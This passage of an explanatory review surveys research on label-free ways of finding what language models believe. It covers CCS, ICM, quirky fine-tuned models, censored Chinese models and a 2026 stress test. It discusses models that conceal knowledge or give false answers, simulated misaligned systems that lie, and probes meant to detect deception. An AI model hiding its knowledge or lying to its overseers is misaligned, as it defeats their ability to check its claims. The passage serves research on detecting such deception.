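Farquhar and colleagues reject the first hypothesis even in the stricter sense. They argue that a model predicts internet text better if it represents the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people, and the claims of superstitions. All of these are consistent under negation. Burns could reply that he was talking about features GPT-n represents consistently, and that the model needs a particular group's view only when the text calls for it. This reply helps if researchers use neutral prompts, but they may not know which prompts are neutral.

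In a discussion post about their paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say they think some features may appear only under particular prompts, and that the model's own knowledge may be one of these. They also expect a very capable system to simulate other very capable systems. A misaligned superintelligence, for instance, would probably have a good model of an aligned one. It might also simulate a near copy of itself that is wrong about the question being investigated, because imagining that one is wrong is a useful way to reason. These simulated systems would know things that humans don't, so a test that excludes human opinion would not exclude them.

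Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, had raised a similar objection based on language models' ability to play roles. He allowed that a model's own knowledge might have a "stronger signal" than other truth-like features, but wanted to see this shown experimentally. Farquhar and colleagues likewise find it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from that of the agents they simulate. A mechanistic demonstration of this would substantially change their minds, because a search could then look for the difference. They tried for some time to think of a property specific to a model's own knowledge, but failed.

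Their evidence that current models contain many such features is weak. They built a dataset of statements implying a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, and tried to show that CCS would find those beliefs, but they got inconsistent predictors with low accuracy. They considered several explanations, including a bug, a model too weak to detect the pattern, and the possibility that their hypothesis was wrong. Most of them still gave the hypothesis a probability of about 90–95%, and one gave it 75%, though they had been more confident before the experiment. They put more than 95% on CCS not being directly helpful for implementing alignment strategies, and 70% on the same being true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general.

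### Choosing without labels

Burns sketched two ways to make the final choice among candidate features. The first is for a GPT-n with only two candidates, its own belief and what a human would say. Researchers would ask questions that only a superhuman model could answer. The human feature should give probabilities near 0.5, because humans wouldn't know the answers, whereas the belief feature should often give probabilities near 0 or 1. Researchers could then tell which feature is the model's belief without knowing the answers themselves.

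A commenter objected that the human feature might also give confident answers, because people are often sure of something false, particularly when someone is deceiving them and they believe they have all the relevant information. Burns replied that researchers can choose the questions and use only those on which they know people have no real opinion. The commenter accepted this and agreed that the strategy "might just work".

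Burns's reply deals with the objection, and the confidence loss in CCS even favours the right candidate on these questions. But because the test selects for confidence, it can exclude human opinion but not a simulated superhuman system, which would be just as confident as GPT-n itself.

The second procedure is for a GPT-n that also represents what a misaligned AI system would say. Suppose researchers have found this feature and the feature for GPT-n's own belief, but don't know which is which. They know where the two disagree, and those are the questions on which the misaligned system would lie. Burns hypothesizes that lying has to be deliberate, and that researchers could make the simulated liar represent that it is lying. They would then try to predict the disagreements twice, once from the representations behind each feature. If the predictions were, say, 95% accurate for one feature and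 70% for the other, the first would be the feature for what the misaligned system would say.

Burns sketched this only very briefly, and some practical questions remain open. Both candidates are directions in the same activations, so researchers would need a way to separate their representations. The idea also assumes that GPT-n doesn't keep track of the liar's lies while forming its own beliefs, although a system that models a liar well might do so. Burns thought the simulated system would probably be unaware of the test, because GPT-n would represent that system for reasons unrelated to the test.

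One commenter proposed to avoid choosing among consistent predictors by rejecting a plan if any of them classifies it differently from obviously good plans. This would catch every plan GPT-n believes to be bad, provided that its belief is among the predictors, but it would also reject some good plans that only a simulated human would think bad. If arbitrary sign choices count as consistent predictors, almost any plan would be rejected. The commenter recognised this and wanted to exclude uninteresting predictors by some measure of simplicity or salience, which brings back the problem of deciding which directions are real features.

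### Adding more rules of logic

Another suggestion was to test whether candidate features follow logical rules beyond negation. If a feature classifies both "P" and "if P then Q" as true, it should also classify "Q" as true, and one can write similar tests for "and" and "or". The commenter who proposed this assumed that more intelligent systems are more consistent, so GPT-n's own beliefs should pass more of these tests than its simulation of a human. They might also pass more than its simulations of other clever systems or imaginary worlds, since using computation to make those coherent is less useful to the model. Christiano also thought that stricter consistency checks would easily rule out most alternatives if truth has a very simple representation.

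Such rules reduce the number of candidates. The statements "P", "Q" and "P and Q" can be classified as true or false in eight ways, but the first two determine whether the third is true, so only four are logically possible, one for each way of assigning truth to P and Q. More rules of this kind would never reduce them further, because logic alone can't determine which independent statements are true.

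The tests could therefore separate GPT-n's beliefs from a less coherent simulation, but not from an equally coherent one. Farquhar and colleagues expect features that represent simulated agents' beliefs to also satisfy additional consistency properties. In their post, they doubt that a superintelligence would have fully coherent probabilities, since even approximating them can require an impractical amount of computation. If they are right, a somewhat incoherent feature could represent GPT-n's real beliefs, and researchers who always chose the most consistent candidate could reject it.

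## Tests of whether label-free methods find truth

Burns's procedures for choosing between truth-like features help only if the model's belief is among the features the search finds. Nobody can yet check this for beliefs that go beyond human knowledge, so researchers have tested easier cases. In most of these tests, they take questions with known answers, add something that competes with the truth, and see which of the two a label-free method finds.

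### Distracting features

Farquhar and colleagues first tested a competing feature that was unrelated to the question. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of their film review prompts and "Shed" to the rest, with the same word for both texts in a contrast pair. On Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, CCS and two simpler label-free methods, the top principal component and a clustering algorithm, had classified the sentiment of the unmodified reviews well. With the added words, their accuracy fell to 50%. The two simpler methods sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and CCS did so perfectly in a substantial number of its 50 runs, which differed only in their random starting point.

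This result puzzled a reader of Farquhar, Varma and colleagues' post about the paper, because a probe that detected only "Banana" would give both texts in a pair the same probability, which the CCS loss penalises. Others explained that the probe detects a combination of words. Its output is high when the text contains "positive" and "Banana" or "negative" and "Shed", and low otherwise. The theorem about arbitrary properties describes probes of this kind, and in this case a linear probe could compute the combination for a meaningless property. A commenter suggested that networks represent such combinations by default because they are useful for later computation.

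In the second experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then stated her opinion of the review (chosen at random) and asked for another opinion. All the label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. On a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the result was as clear only when Alice repeated her opinion more emphatically.

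Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion, "positive" or "negative", matches the word at the end of the text, rather than represent her belief. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models have separate features for other people's beliefs. It is better evidence that label-free methods pick up whatever is most prominent, since this is true under either explanation.

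In the third experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the question itself. The task was to classify a text's topic, and the prompt included worked examples in which Alice answered correctly unless the topic was a company. She got those wrong on purpose because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. Those probes were still accurate on other topics. The other label-free methods mostly gave the correct topic. Simple word matching explains this result less easily than the earlier ones, although Farquhar and colleagues don't claim to know that the feature these probes found tracks a belief either.

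Researchers could try to avoid such distractions with a plain prompt, but that is not always the best prompt. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the methods were more accurate on Chinchilla when the prompt introduced a professor who interprets questions literally. A prompt with the same instructions but no professor also helped. The differences were less systematic on other models. Without labels, a researcher would not know which prompt to prefer. A dataset may also contain patterns that nobody has noticed, such as every question starting with either "What" or "Why".

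Farquhar and colleagues had hoped to build a deception detector that compared a model's claims with its knowledge. Because of these experiments and the theorems, they are very confident that CCS will not directly help alignment. Their doubts about consistency-based methods in general depend more on the argument about simulated agents, because the experiments did not test methods that use richer consistency properties.

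### Models that know more than they answer

In 2022, Burns wanted better settings for testing whether a method can recover what a model knows when its answers are false. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built some in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) by fine-tuning models to make systematic errors in certain contexts. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and, when it contained "Bob", to make a particular kind of mistake, such as accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high. The researchers made 96 such models from eight base models and twelve datasets.

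They used AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, to measure how well a probe ranks true examples above false ones. They then calculated how much of the gap between an untruthful and a truthful predictor the probe closed. The best probe, a supervised one on contrast pairs, closed 89% of the gap when trained on Alice's contexts and tested on Bob's. It closed 75% when trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones.

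In the same test from easy to hard questions, CCS closed 54% of the gap. But restricting the training data to Alice's easy questions requires knowing where the model answers truthfully. When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on all the examples, which they describe as its intended use, it closed only 15% of the gap, an AUROC of about 0.58 given an average floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Even this result required correct labels to decide which of the probe's outputs meant "true". A probe trained with correct labels in Bob's contexts closed 98% of the gap, so the activations did contain the truth, but CCS mostly failed to find it when the training data mixed truthful and untruthful contexts.

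A model that learned its errors in a short round of fine-tuning may hide knowledge less thoroughly than one whose dishonesty arose in ordinary training, or may just hide it differently. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) therefore used Chinese models that their developers had trained to censor politically sensitive topics. These models often refuse to answer or give false answers, but they sometimes answer correctly, which indicates that they have the information.

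One of the two main models revealed 26% of the relevant facts over ten responses to each of 90 questions, and 73% after fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics. The fine-tuning data contained none of these facts, so they must have come from the model. When the researchers presented a censored model's own response as if another model had written it, the censored model judged its accuracy almost as well as an uncensored model did. Supervised probes did about as well on the smaller model but worse on the larger one. No technique eliminated false responses.

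For this kind of concealment, then, asking the model in a different way may work as well as examining its activations. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, examined the same issue with exact labels. They gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 proposed conclusions to logical arguments, half of them valid, and asked whether each one followed. It answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A supervised probe on its activations distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

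Most of this information was also in the output. Before choosing a word, the model computes scores for "YES" and "NO". The score for "YES" was always higher, but by a wider margin for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.89. Moving the threshold so that the model answered "YES" half the time raised its accuracy to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank from 0.08 to less than 0.01.

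Calibrated zero-shot accuracy involves the same adjustment, so it was a better baseline for CCS than raw zero-shot accuracy. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. This is a broad conclusion from synthetic tasks and models of at most 8 billion parameters. It also applies only to models with a suitable output to read, which DeBERTa did not have when Burns and colleagues gave it text without masks.

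### Labels that predict one another

Burns later joined Anthropic and co-authored *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which uses a model's output probabilities directly instead of training a probe. ICM searches for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another, then fine-tunes the model on those labels.

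ICM gives each possible set of labels a score:

*U* = α*P* − *I*

*P* = Σᵢ log P(label *i* | example *i*, all other labelled examples)

Here *P* measures mutual predictability, *I* counts logical inconsistencies, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose there are three examples. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 given the other two, *P* is 3 × log 0.9, or about −0.3. If each probability is 0.5, *P* is about −2.1. The first set of labels scores higher because it follows a pattern the model can use to predict each label. Labels would also be predictable if they were all the same, so *I* penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one maths problem as correct.

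There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all. ICM starts with about eight random labels, picks another example, and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the existing labels. It then fixes any contradictions this causes, changing earlier labels if necessary. If the new set scores higher, ICM keeps it. If the score drops by Δ, ICM still keeps the new set with probability exp(−Δ/*T*), where *T* falls during the search. Accepting some worse sets early on makes the search less likely to get stuck.

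With Llama 3 models, ICM matched training on correct labels for TruthfulQA and for checking solutions to school maths problems. It outperformed training on crowdsourced human labels at judging which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. Wen and colleagues thought the results seemed too good to be true, so they repeated the experiment with the labels removed from the data file, and one co-author replicated the findings with different code. They also used a variant of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched a version trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

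One task comes closer to Burns's problem because people are bad at it. The model had to tell which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. Human annotators were right 60% of the time, and ICM reached 80%, the same as training on correct labels. This shows that a method without labels can be more accurate than the people who would otherwise have supplied them. But the bloggers had stated their gender, so the researchers could check the answers.

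ICM can only find concepts that are salient to the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance, since nothing in the task pointed to the sun. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the work by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, adds that the algorithm does not work with long inputs, because it has to fit many examples into the prompt, and that it still needs human input, such as a description of the task.

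Nobody labels the examples for ICM, but it isn't unsupervised in Burns's stricter sense, because it relies on the model's outputs. Labels that follow a widespread human belief could be just as predictable as labels that follow the truth. ICM's labels did follow the truth on TruthfulQA, but people have written corrections to many of the misconceptions in that benchmark, so a model can learn the right answers from human text.

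*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes a theoretical explanation of why methods like ICM work. It treats the pretrained model as a prior and shows that the most coherent set of behaviours is the one with the shortest description under that prior. Optimising for coherence therefore favours simple solutions, much as regularisation does in supervised training. The paper calls the optimisation unsupervised but the full training pipeline semi-supervised. Its guarantee is tightest when the model closely approximates the process that generated the data. It is much less clear that a model trained on human text does this for questions that no human author could answer.

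An alternative to ICM is to label the examples, put some of those labels into the prompt, label the examples again, and repeat. Some of the researchers behind the 2026 stress test had earlier found that this bootstrapping produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute.

### The 2026 stress test

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual datasets make label-free methods look better than they are. In many of them, truth is the most salient feature, true and false examples are equally common, and every question has an answer the model can give. Canavan and colleagues built datasets without these advantages. They tested bootstrapping, CCS and the top principal component, along with probes trained on easy labelled questions in the hope that they would also work on harder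 ones. Most experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, and some used Llama 3.1 70B.

To make other features salient, the researchers took maths problems with one correct and one incorrect solution and added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of the two answers at random. Most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation of one solution mostly reduced accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense mostly by less than 2. The researchers attribute the difference to the professor's opinion being more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. Normalising clusters of activations separately, a method designed to reduce such distractions, did not appreciably reduce the effect of the professor's opinion.

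The next dataset contains political statements with separate, uncorrelated labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, all the methods gave labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy, as they should. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, almost all of them still gave labels that matched political leaning better. This is stronger evidence than the "Banana" experiment that the problem could arise in practice, because the distracting feature was already in the data instead of being added for the test.

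Unbalanced data caused problems less consistently. When all the maths solutions in the training set were correct, CCS and the principal component did much worse than with a balanced set. When all the solutions were incorrect, they did about as well or better. The second result surprised the researchers, because subtracting the means should have removed the information about truth in both cases. They also tested whether methods could recognise malicious sequences of computer commands after training on data that was at least 99% safe. Only the probe trained on easy labelled questions instead of this data exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the larger model and 0.67 on the smaller one.

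For the third challenge, they mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, which have no factual answer. A good method should give extreme scores to the maths solutions and middling scores to the political claims. If *G* stands for the maths scores and *Q* for the political ones, with means μ_G and μ_Q, the measure was:

relative confidence = ½Var(*G*) / [½Var(*G*) + ½Var(*Q*) + ¼(μ_G − μ_Q)²]

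This measure is 100% if all political claims get the average maths score, and 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Every label-free or easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, even though some ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8.

This overconfidence is a problem for Burns's idea of using confidence to tell the model's own belief from human opinion. If probes also give confident scores to questions with no factual answer, their confidence is weaker evidence of which feature they have found. But political values differ from unknown facts, and a model may have strong associations with a political claim that it would not have with an obscure technical one.

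Canavan and colleagues also tested two possible remedies. The first combined a CCS loss on the hard questions with supervised training on easy ones. The second combined many probes, in the hope that truth is among the salient features even if it is not the most salient. This is close to Burns's idea of finding all the truth-like features and then choosing among them. They took 128 or 256 directions, either random or the top principal components, and weighted them in two ways.

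The first kind of weighting gave each new probe a weight of 1 if it agreed with the existing ensemble on more than half of the examples, and −1 otherwise. This requires no labels, but it follows the majority of probes, which may be tracking something other than truth. The second kind gave much more weight to probes that did well on easy questions with known answers, which were comparisons of two numbers. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on these questions got about 55 (e⁴) times the weight of one that did no better than chance.

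On the political statements, the ensembles of principal components were the only method that did not favour political leaning when the question was about factual correctness. This gives some support to the idea that truth can be a salient feature even if it isn't the first one a method finds. But the ensembles did not reliably solve any of the three challenges, and the version that uses easy questions needs human labels to choose between the features.

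The stress test did not include methods that fine-tune the model, so it covered bootstrapping but not the full version of ICM. It also did not include models that deliberately interfere with the test. Like the other experiments, it used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, so they could tell when a method had found a professor's opinion or a political leaning. Canavan and colleagues warn that on a question people cannot check, the same failure could go unnoticed until it had serious consequences.
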